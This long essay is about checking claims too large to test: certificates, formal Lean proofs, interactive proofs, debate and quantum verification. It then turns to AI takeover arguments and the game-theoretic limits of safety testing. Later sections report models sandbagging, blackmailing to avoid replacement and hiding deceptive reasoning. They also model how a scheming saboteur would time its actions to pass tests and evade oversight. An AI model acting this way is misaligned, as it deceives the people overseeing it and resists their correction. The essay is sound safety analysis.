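*Pushing the boundaries of cryptography in a security vulnerability report* (2018), a post on Microsoft's blog The Old New Thing, describes a report from someone who claimed to have found a fast way to factor the large numbers used in RSA encryption. The finder claimed that the running time grew only in proportion to the length of the number. The method had factored numbers of up to 64 bits, the largest in less than a second. But the finder would not try a 2,048-bit number, saying a laptop was too weak, and told Microsoft to use one of its more powerful computers.

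One way to check the claim was to extrapolate the running time. A 2,048-bit number is 32 times as long as a 64-bit number, so if the finder was right, the laptop would need about 32 seconds. Another was to ask for one large factorisation, which anyone could have checked by multiplying the two factors, without understanding the method or trusting the finder. Microsoft suggested a number from one of the root signing keys on which web security depends, but the finder refused to produce a factorisation.

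Microsoft had also worked through the method and estimated that a 2,048-bit number would require storing about 2²⁵⁶ values. By the same reasoning, a k-bit number would require about 2^(k/8).

| Length in bits | Values needed |
|---|---|
| 32 | 16 |
| 64 | 256 |
| 128 | 65,536 |
| 256 | about 4 billion |
| 2,048 | about 10⁷⁷ |

A laptop seems to process 256 values as quickly as 16, so the small trials could not show whether growth was exponential or linear. Developers who extrapolate a scaling law from small models run a similar risk.

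### Certificates

The two factors would have been a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check, however long the evidence took to find. Most people would need several minutes to find the factors of 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 is 8,051. The gap is far wider for a number like RSA-896, and it makes the factors of RSA-2048 an effective trigger.

Some questions have an obvious certificate only if the answer is yes. 3SUM, for example, is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. If three do, those numbers are the certificate. If none do, the evidence has to cover every triple, and a list of a billion numbers has more than 10²⁶ of them. Safety claims usually have the same form, because one harmful reply proves that the engineering assistant can misbehave, but no single reply proves that it never will.

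A certificate reduces the computation needed to check a claim, but somebody still has to find the certificate. If the engineering company claims that its assistant could invent a self-copying machine in a year of computing, it has no design to show until someone has done that year of computing. A mathematical proof can sometimes make this unnecessary by establishing how a computation would go at sizes too large to run.

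### Algorithms too large to time

The textbook method for 3SUM takes about n² steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and many computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model had found the algorithm while trying to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, writing 16 million tokens without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result.

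Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm is faster than the old one by a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008.

For n^0.0008 to equal 2, n has to be 2^(1/0.0008), which is 2¹²⁵⁰ or about 10³⁷⁶. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. On a list of 10¹⁸ numbers, the saving would be about 3%, and that is before counting the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. The old method would almost certainly be faster on any list that fits in a computer, so timing the two programs would wrongly suggest that it scales better.

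The main evidence that 3SUM was hard had been that people kept failing to find a faster algorithm. Later the same month, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Testers often rely on the same kind of evidence, repeated failure, when they argue that nobody will ever produce a certain input.

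Matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third, offers a much larger saving. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed for tables with n rows grows no faster than about n^(9/4), or n^2.25. The best earlier exponent was about 2.371. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent would double the speed for tables with about 300 rows. But OpenAI's proof did not construct an explicit algorithm, so there was nothing to run. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed one, but its constants are too large for any practical use, which makes it what computer scientists call a galactic algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proved the same bound in a different way and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system of the relevant kind.

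OpenAI claims in a paper that any method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). In November it published a computer-checked proof for methods that never divide. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the minimum is 500 million, while the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications. No experiment could have established this minimum at any size, because it applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

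### An attack for computers that do not exist

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm that its models had found for attacking lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The attack applies to grids with extra symmetry, which two US standards use because the symmetry makes encryption more efficient. It requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. An engineer quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* said that this makes such findings hard to verify.

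A proof can establish how many steps an algorithm takes even if no machine exists that can run it, because the number of steps is a mathematical fact. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims about Claude's theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems have a machine-checked proof. The proof establishes that the attack needs fewer steps than earlier methods for large enough keys. Anthropic acknowledges in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that the attack is far slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 researchers estimated how many quantum operations it would take to break today's encryption this way, and the number has at least 302 digits.

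The person who found the factoring method had results for small numbers and extrapolated to large ones. Here the proof covers very large keys, but the practical worry is about much smaller ones. The proof shows that security grows more slowly with key size than people believed, but it doesn't show whether a better version of the attack could break real keys. The panel expects the attack to improve and recommends that organisations continue moving to the new encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old kind with far fewer operations.

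### What a proof checked in Lean establishes

A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, readers do not have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it, so people could accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Checking a proof in Lean catches mistakes that a tired reader overlooks, such as a wrong sign. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the error had invalidated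 a central argument and spread to two papers that relied on it. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness. Most of the remaining risk is in the statement, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean when both numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be true but differ from the one its author intended.

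The definition of a "step" matters just as much for claims about running time. In 1979 Adi Shamir proved that an integer can be factored in a number of arithmetic steps proportional to its length, which is what Microsoft's correspondent claimed. But Shamir counted each multiplication as one step, however long the numbers were, and his method produces numbers too long for any computer to store. A careless formal statement of "fast factoring" could therefore be proved without having any bearing on encryption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoid this problem by limiting each step to numbers of modest length.

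A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. The matrix multiplication proof leaves out methods that use division, but this is not a serious gap for real or complex numbers, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not save multiplications in problems of this type. The 3SUM proof covers the main algorithm for whole numbers, but the list of certified theorems does not include the version for real numbers.

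Sometimes a formal proof does not match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but someone who studies the paper to learn why it is true may be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

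The engineering company could make a more damaging mistake. Suppose it proves that its assistant warns the customer about every self-copying machine that works in a simulation. If a bug makes the simulation reject every design, the theorem is true of any assistant, even one that never warns anybody. Lean would still accept the proof. To find the mistake, a person would have to read the definitions and try them on a few examples.

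### How a weak checker can verify a stronger prover

A written proof has to contain everything the checker needs. In an interactive proof, the checker can ask questions, and if it chooses them at random, it can catch false claims by a prover with far more computing power. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1990, lets a checker verify a total over an enormous number of cases after calculating only one case itself.

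Suppose a request to the assistant has three yes-or-no features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The assistant fails if x₃ is 1, or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. This formula gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

The prover claims that the assistant fails in 5 of the 8 possible cases. The checker could easily count the failures here, but the method is the same when there are too many cases to count. It relies on the fact that g can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. Both sides do all arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, so −13 is the same as 88.

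1. The prover adds up g over all values of x₂ and x₃ but leaves x₁ open as t, and sends the result, t + 2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 3 = 5, which matches the claim.
2. The checker picks a random value for x₁, say 3, for which the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. The prover now has to justify this 5. It sets x₁ to 3, adds up g over x₃, leaves x₂ open, and sends 3t + 1. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 1 + 4 = 5, as required.
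3. The checker picks 5 for x₂, which gives 16. The prover sends g with only x₃ open, 15 − 14t. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 15 + 1 = 16.
4. The checker picks 2 for x₃, which gives −13. It then calculates g(3, 5, 2) itself, gets 15 + 2 − 30 = −13, and accepts the claim.

If the prover falsely claims 6 failures, it needs a formula in the first step whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 2t + 2. The correct formula is t + 2, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. Unless the checker picks that value, the prover has to defend another false number in the next step. With x₁ = 3, for example, it has to justify 8 when the correct value is 5. The final calculation exposes the error unless the prover was lucky in one of the three rounds, which has a probability of at most 3/101, or about 3%. Using a large prime instead of 101 makes this probability negligible.

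With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ cases, but the checker needs only 100 short rounds and one calculation of g. Shamir used this method in 1990 to prove that a checker with limited time can verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve with limited memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long.

This seems close to the guarantee the company wants, which would cover all inputs after testing very few. But the prover still has to find the total. If nobody can add up 10³⁰ cases, the prover needs a shortcut based on how the model works, much like a mechanistic estimate. The company also has to express the assistant and its failures as a formula simple enough for the protocol, but a large language model is not a short formula in yes-or-no features.

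### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version, called debate, for claims that have no formula. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. Suppose the assistant returns four hundred pages of changes to the self-copying machine, and one debater claims that the changes make it safer. The judge cannot check all the pages, so the debater divides the claim into smaller ones and the opponent picks the one it considers false. They repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check, such as a single calculation on page 212. If lying about any part loses the debate, a debater does best to be honest about every part.

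Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge with limited time could settle the same class of questions as in Shamir's theorem by judging a debate between perfect players. But perfect players may need unlimited computing power, which real AI systems lack, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described experiments with human debaters in which some false arguments had so many plausible steps that the honest side could not find the faulty one, even though they knew the conclusion was wrong.

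In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with an amount of work not much greater than the length of the full argument, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. The judge has to answer only a small number of questions, and that number does not grow with the length of the argument. The theorem assumes that there is a complete argument made of steps a person can judge, and that the honest debater can write it out. If the judgements are uncertain, it also assumes that small errors in them do not change the conclusion much. The theorem does not cover an AI system that is right for reasons it cannot spell out.

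The same three researchers addressed arguments with hidden flaws in 2025. In their protocol, one system, the prover, divides a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, even if it never finds the flaw. It can do this with about as much computing power as the prover has.

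The 2025 theorem assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right is not stable. If each step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Many engineering arguments are like this, since a machine can fail because of one bad part. An argument that rests on several independent safety checks fits the stability assumption much better.

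Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Each quotation therefore served as a small certificate, which may explain much of the gain. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in the same year. Judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but not consistently on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone saw the same question.

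In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading a debate than after advice from a single AI system. In all these experiments the researchers already knew the correct answers. The results are encouraging for questions where one side can point to evidence, but the four hundred pages may contain a danger that no one can point to.

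Even a very successful debate would not prove that a model is safe to use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues set out four other conditions a developer would have to show, none of which follows from the theorems. Training must make the model good at the debate game, winning the game must require honesty, the model must stay honest in use, and the use must tolerate occasional errors.

### Checking a quantum computer with simpler circuits

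Physicists faced a similar problem when they claimed that quantum computers could do something ordinary computers could not. In 2019 Google ran random programs, called circuits, on a chip with 53 quantum bits. Each run produced a string of 53 zeros and ones, and a correctly working chip should produce some strings more often than others. Google measured how well the chip worked with

F = 2⁵³ × (average of p(x)) − 1,

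where p(x) is the probability that a perfect chip would produce the string x, averaged over the strings that the real chip produced. F is about 1 for a perfect chip and 0 for random noise. The trouble is that calculating p(x) requires simulating the circuit, which Google had chosen because it was too hard to simulate.

So Google also ran simplified circuits. In some, it removed the operations that connected the two halves of the chip, so an ordinary computer could simulate each half separately. On circuits small enough to simulate in full, the simplified and full versions gave closely matching values of F. Google then assumed that the values would also match on the hardest circuits, and estimated an F of about 0.2%, which is small but clearly above zero.

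Two of Google's extrapolations have since been tested, and only one held up. Yong Liu and colleagues calculated three million of the missing probabilities in 8.5 days on a Chinese supercomputer and got 0.191%, close to Google's estimate of 0.224%. That estimate held up because the simplified circuits used the same hardware, with the same sources of error. Google had also estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match what its chip did in 200 seconds, but in 2022 Feng Pan and colleagues reported doing a comparable task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. Google's estimate failed because it assumed that nobody would find a much better algorithm.

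If a quantum computer factored RSA-2048, anyone could check the result by multiplying the factors, so no one would need to extrapolate. Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 that an ordinary computer can also check much more general quantum computations through an interactive proof. Mahadev's protocol assumes that even a quantum computer cannot solve a certain unstructured lattice problem. Anthropic's other papers of November 2026 increased the company's confidence in problems of this kind.

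### Why nobody can prove that a model will behave well

Every method described here starts from a precise claim, and researchers have proved some precise claims about neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied small networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Each had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that within certain input ranges a network never outputs an all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, including those nobody has tried.

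There is no agreed way to state formally that the assistant will behave well. Some claims are easy to state, such as a limit on the length of replies, but proving them would not rule out harm. A proof that a second model never flags a reply would be only as reliable as that model's judgments. To prove that nobody will get hurt, the company would need a mathematical description of the customer, the machine and the place where the machine will dig. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed work on such descriptions in 2024, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". A proof based on such a description would apply to the real world only as far as the description is accurate.

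The company can get further by asking for a proof with each design than by trying to prove things about the assistant. When the assistant designs a gearbox, it could also supply a proof that no tooth will bear more than a stated load, and a simple program could reject any design whose proof fails. This would work even for untested inputs and an untrusted assistant, because the program examines only the design and the proof. Engineers know which loads break a gear, but for a self-copying machine they would first have to define "safe" mathematically, without ever having seen one run.

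## What if the decisive situation can happen only once?

Nobody has seen a self-copying machine run, but engineers could build one somewhere isolated, watch it fail and build a safer one. They could not do this with an AI system that has a real chance to take permanent control from humans. If the system took control, nobody could retrain it and try again.

### The argument from a single trial

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, developed it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five premises:

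1. Someone will build an AI system that is able to take control from humanity.
2. If the system does so, nobody can correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore train and test systems only in conditions where a failure does limited harm.
4. A real opportunity to take control differs from those conditions in ways that can change how a system behaves.
5. Present methods cannot make good behaviour carry over across such a difference.

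Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the first system able to take power will almost certainly do so, and that everyone will die.

Yudkowsky defends the first premise by arguing that restraint would only cause a delay. Chips are widely available and knowledge spreads, so within two years of the first developer being able to build such a system, perhaps five others could too. The third premise follows from the second, since nobody can train a system by letting it kill its operators and then marking the result as wrong. Yudkowsky supports the fourth by pointing out that a more capable system has new options and new ways of thinking. Some problems may first appear at that level, and others may return after developers thought they had fixed them.

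Karnofsky's comparison with King Lear supports the fourth premise. In most distribution shifts, a system makes mistakes because the new inputs are unfamiliar. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the shift to real power arguably the most inconvenient one possible, since AI systems may change their behaviour because they can now defeat humanity.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that staging the opportunity would not solve this problem. If testers told a system that it controlled a weapon, for instance, only a system that is easy to fool would believe them, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. The engineering company has the same problem with its mock-up of the self-copying machine.

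The first four premises show that nobody can test the decisive situation directly, but the claim that the system will fail in it depends on the fifth. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think training can produce good behaviour without producing the drives that would sustain it in other situations, and that the actual drives may be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. They think the problem is solvable, and Yudkowsky expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve it. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which the two accept that designers of space probes sometimes succeed on the first try, with robust tools and strong predictive theories. They say AI developers have neither such tools nor such theories.

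Several critics accept that the danger is serious but not that disaster is nearly certain. Clara Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, and in a comment that appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED* she agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die. She objects to the book's much stronger claim that current techniques will necessarily fail and that nothing anyone now plans to do can work. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in an exchange in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other side of that exchange argues that even a 10% chance of ruin would condemn the race to build such systems. A 10% chance may well justify stopping, but it is a very different prediction from the book's.

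### Conclusions that weaker versions never reached

Soares separately argued, in notes on a draft of Karnofsky's post, that a system may pass every test sincerely and later become dangerous because it has worked something out.

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to believe that the Earth is flat. This is easy while the system knows little. But as it learns trigonometry, maps and the lengths of shadows in two Egyptian cities, it becomes able to calculate the Earth's circumference, as Eratosthenes did. Before then, it was not concealing a belief in a round Earth, because it had none. The developer could not have caught the belief at an early stage either, because it grew out of trigonometry, which the developer wants the system to know.

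Soares thinks the same can happen with deception. For many goals, a system could in fact get further by deceiving its operators. Developers could try to make this false, which Soares considers as hard as solving alignment. They could try to keep the system from noticing it, which gets harder as the system gets better at discovering things. Or they could try to keep the system from acting on it, which may work until the system finds a new way of looking at its situation that its trained aversions do not cover.

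The engineering assistant, for example, might learn never to conceal a defect. A later version might infer that inspectors rarely read past the tenth appendix, and that disclosing a defect in the fourteenth gets the machine approved. It would not classify this as concealment. Neither tests of the earlier version nor a perfect reading of its internal workings would have revealed this strategy, because that version had not yet developed it. Measuring whether the model recognises tests would not have helped either, because the strategy does not depend on recognising them.

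Retesting each new version helps only partly, because it misses whatever an agent works out after its last test, during weeks of work on a single task. Soares expects that researchers could produce small examples of this in a laboratory, so people may recognize the problem in advance. It would still be hard to fix, because the ability to find unexpected solutions also makes the system useful.

### Carlsmith's four steps

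The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test the decisive case, and calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". But people sometimes get such things right. Carlsmith is confident that a friend called Bob would not shoot him if handed a gun, though Bob has never had the chance, and the first attempt to land people on the moon succeeded. In these essays, an input is dangerous if it gives a system a real chance of taking control, and safe otherwise. A system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

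In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith published shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, the task has four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this good behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to others, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs too.
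4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

The first step requires someone to judge work that humans may not understand. Carlsmith suggests giving this job to many copies of the last generation of AI that developers had reason to trust, with plenty of time to do it. The step leaves some room for error, because a model accidentally rewarded in training for cheating on programming tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world. But nobody yet knows how far such habits spread.

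Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, and an error there is much more serious. A competent schemer behaves just like an honest system, so watching behaviour is not enough. Researchers need tools for reading a model's internal workings, practice on model organisms, or a real schemer that makes a mistake. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it may only teach it to hide better, as with Hubinger's overseer. It is safer to change the training in some other way and use the detector to check the result, though repeating this many times also favours models that the detector misses.

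Staged opportunities would help greatly with this step if they worked. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can count on them, partly because a model may recognise a real opportunity that depends on new technology much more easily than researchers can fake one. If researchers could edit a model's beliefs about the world directly, they might instead induce something like a convincing hallucination.

For the third step, Carlsmith imagines an AI system with access to a button that gives it more computing power. Pressing it would help with almost any task, but the developers train the system not to. They have never tested the system with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can, however, leave fans of three other teams, the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, out of training and then test the system on each group. If it never presses the button, the developers have good reason to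 expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided that the system is not trying to mislead the developers.

This inference by similarity is strong because nothing about Dolphins fans makes the button more tempting. Carlsmith acknowledges that a real chance to take power may be more tempting than any safe input. To keep the difference small, Carlsmith wants developers to increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. Trusting a friend with your money is different from trusting them with it just after a drug has made them far more intelligent. The rule also answers part of Soares's point, since a system whose new abilities lead it to new conclusions would reach many of them while it still has no dangerous options.

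The fourth step looks easiest, because sabotage, escape and attacks on people plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

Carlsmith also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares demand too much of a system's motives. If a system were going to reshape the whole future according to its values, a small flaw in them might ruin everything. But a system that only has to refuse certain actions can have odd motives and still be safe. Suppose one system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which leads to the same actions in all but a few cases. The difference matters only if the system meets one of those cases and it is dangerous. Similarly, image classifiers recognise cats differently from humans, and people can fool them with altered pictures, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

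However, a system strongly pursuing some goal may look for any action its scruples happen to permit, whereas a classifier does not look for the pictures on which it fails. Carlsmith accepts this problem, which is worst when a system has many routes to power, because blocking the routes that involve lying leaves the others open. The reply therefore seems to me much stronger for systems with few routes to power than for a superintelligence.

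### Testing as a game

A system that may behave well on purpose turns testing into a game. Suppose a scheming system sees what looks like a chance to take control. It gains V if the chance is real, loses C if the chance is a test, and gets nothing if it does not act. If it believes that a share f of such chances are tests, acting is worthwhile only when

(1 − f)V > fC.

With V = 10 and C = 1, this becomes 10 − 10f > f, so the system acts unless f is above 10/11, meaning it believes there are more than ten tests for every real opportunity. In general, the system acts unless it believes the number of tests per real opportunity exceeds V/C.

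The number of tests needed changes if the system notices clues about whether it is being tested. Suppose it sees a detail that appears in 90% of real opportunities but only 1% of tests. Only tests with that detail can deter it, so the developer needs 90 times as many tests.

| Situation, with C = 1 | Tests per real opportunity needed to deter the system |
|---|---|
| V = 10, no clues | more than 10 |
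| V = 10, a clue 90 times as common in real opportunities | more than 900 |
| V = 10, a clue that never appears in tests | no number is enough |
| V = 1,000,000, no clues | more than 1,000,000 |
| V = 10, real attempts succeed 1 time in 10 and otherwise cost C | more than 0.1 |

The fourth row is less discouraging than it looks because a developer can run a million tests, though control of the world might be worth a very large V to a system that wants it. The third row is worse, because a single detail that nobody can fake makes every test irrelevant. The last row describes a different remedy, which is to reduce the chance that a takeover would succeed. In Patel's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith says that an AI weighing a takeover would have to consider what it would gain, its chance of success and how good its alternative is. Monitoring and security lower the chance of success without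 anyone having to fool the system.

Deterrence also hides schemers, because a deterred schemer passes every test, just as an honest system does. It may act later if the tests become less convincing or it has more to gain. Tests reveal a schemer only if it mistakes one for a real opportunity.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse a longer game. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never writes sabotaged code, releases it for 10,000 uses. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be honest or a saboteur. If a saboteur would spoil 1% of its programs whatever the circumstances, 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds that the assistant is one to less than 1 in 20,000. If a saboteur can recognise every test, clean results leave the odds even.

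The intermediate case is a saboteur that cannot tell tests from use and wants to spoil as many programs as possible. Its best strategy is to spoil about 1 program in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it spoils about ten programs. Testing therefore often catches it, and limits the damage when it does not. But a system that needs to succeed only once can act less often. Its best rate is about 1 in 4,200, by the same calculation that Hubinger used for rare misbehaviour. At that rate, it has a 79% chance of passing the tests and then a 91% chance of acting at least once.

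Suppose instead that 1 real use in 100 contains unmistakable proof that it is real, and that the tests contain no clues about whether they are real. The saboteur's best strategy is to wait for that proof. It then passes every test, no matter how many are run, and spoils about 100 programs.

Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against taking their numbers as facts about real systems. Current AI systems may not calculate in this way, but selection can produce the same behaviour without any calculation. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

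### Gradual change and early failures

Many critics doubt that there will be one big jump from safe conditions to dangerous ones. If abilities grow in small steps, each system resembles the one before it, and developers can give it slightly more responsibility and see what happens. According to Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who liked much of the book, expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives. Carlsmith adds that no single system has to stay safe all the way from human level to superintelligence. Each generation only has to be safe enough to help with the next. And if a system gets a chance to escape and improve itself without limit, the weaker system at the start has to refuse.

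The game supports the idea that failures would come early. Without the tests, a system acts if pV > (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that a real attempt succeeds. With V = 10 and C = 1, it waits until p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A more ambitious system, with V = 1,000, acts as soon as p is above about 0.1%, when its attempt will almost certainly fail. If systems differ in ambition, or some overestimate their chances, the more ambitious or overconfident ones will act first. Developers would then have failed attempts to study long before any system was likely to succeed.

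Under the same formula, gradual progress can produce a sudden change. When p rises from 8% to 10%, the first system's abilities hardly change, but it goes from never acting to acting immediately. If developers retrain or withdraw every system that acts too early, the remaining ones may be those that wait, as happened with the digital organisms.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect late surprises. If hiding one's aims is a problem that appears at a typical time, with half of the other problems of superintelligence appearing before it and half after, then the later half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. AI capabilities may also increase in large steps. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because giving it ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips.

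Early failures help only if people respond to them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each warning may look minor, and a slightly worse one the next year may not seem newsworthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. This seems to me the best objection to relying on gradual change, since small steps help only if people learn from each one.

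Some defenders of gradual progress claim less for it than their opponents think. Collier says that gradual progress does not lead her to expect that everything will be fine, and MacAskill also denies that things will be fine as long as current trends continue.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some observations support the idea that systems will behave differently when it matters. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning on a biology test whose documentation said a high score would prevent the model's release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. They also report that when OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. Both results fit the game, but the models wrote their reasoning in plain language, at least at first, which a competent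 schemer would avoid.

The same paper reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of one test in which it believed another model was about to replace it. People who worried about AI had long predicted that systems would resist replacement, so the result supports their theory about the behavior that goals lead to. It also supports the critics who expect failures to appear early, because the model acted when it was too weak to do lasting harm rather than waiting.

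The incidents of 2026 are also mixed evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own resemble the rogue AI that some people fear. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were failures that people survived, noticed and investigated, as the gradual view predicts. But OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that tests of its less persistent predecessors had not revealed, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from new abilities.

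The systems' goals also matter. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that misbehaving models had mostly pursued recognisable aims, such as finishing a task, and that there were no especially worrying cases of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal. The 2026 break-ins do not clearly change this, because the models seemed to be pursuing either their assigned tasks or information about how an evaluation was scored.

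Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count every case of bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence but ignore cases of good behaviour. Models follow instructions fairly well in many situations unlike their training, and this should count too. It is evidence about the third step but only weak evidence about the second, because a schemer would also behave well.

Both sides should therefore give little weight to another clean set of results from a system that can recognise tests. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for the kind of theory that lets engineers predict what an untried machine will do, and Carlsmith wants a mature science of how AI behaviour generalises. Developers could work towards both by publishing forecasts of how a new model's behaviour will change, and which new failures will appear, before they give it more ability or wider permissions. They would then compare the forecasts with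 what happens. They could also trace a known failure, such as one of the break-ins, to a cause inside the model and use that cause to predict failures in other settings.

If a model passed every behavioural and internal check and then abused the first unannounced, low-stakes opportunity it got, Carlsmith would have to count that as a failure of the second step. A long run of accurate forecasts, including some across large jumps in ability, would be good evidence for Carlsmith's approach, but Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that every successful forecast was about a system with no real chance to take power. Carlsmith concedes that some uncertainty of this kind may be impossible to remove.
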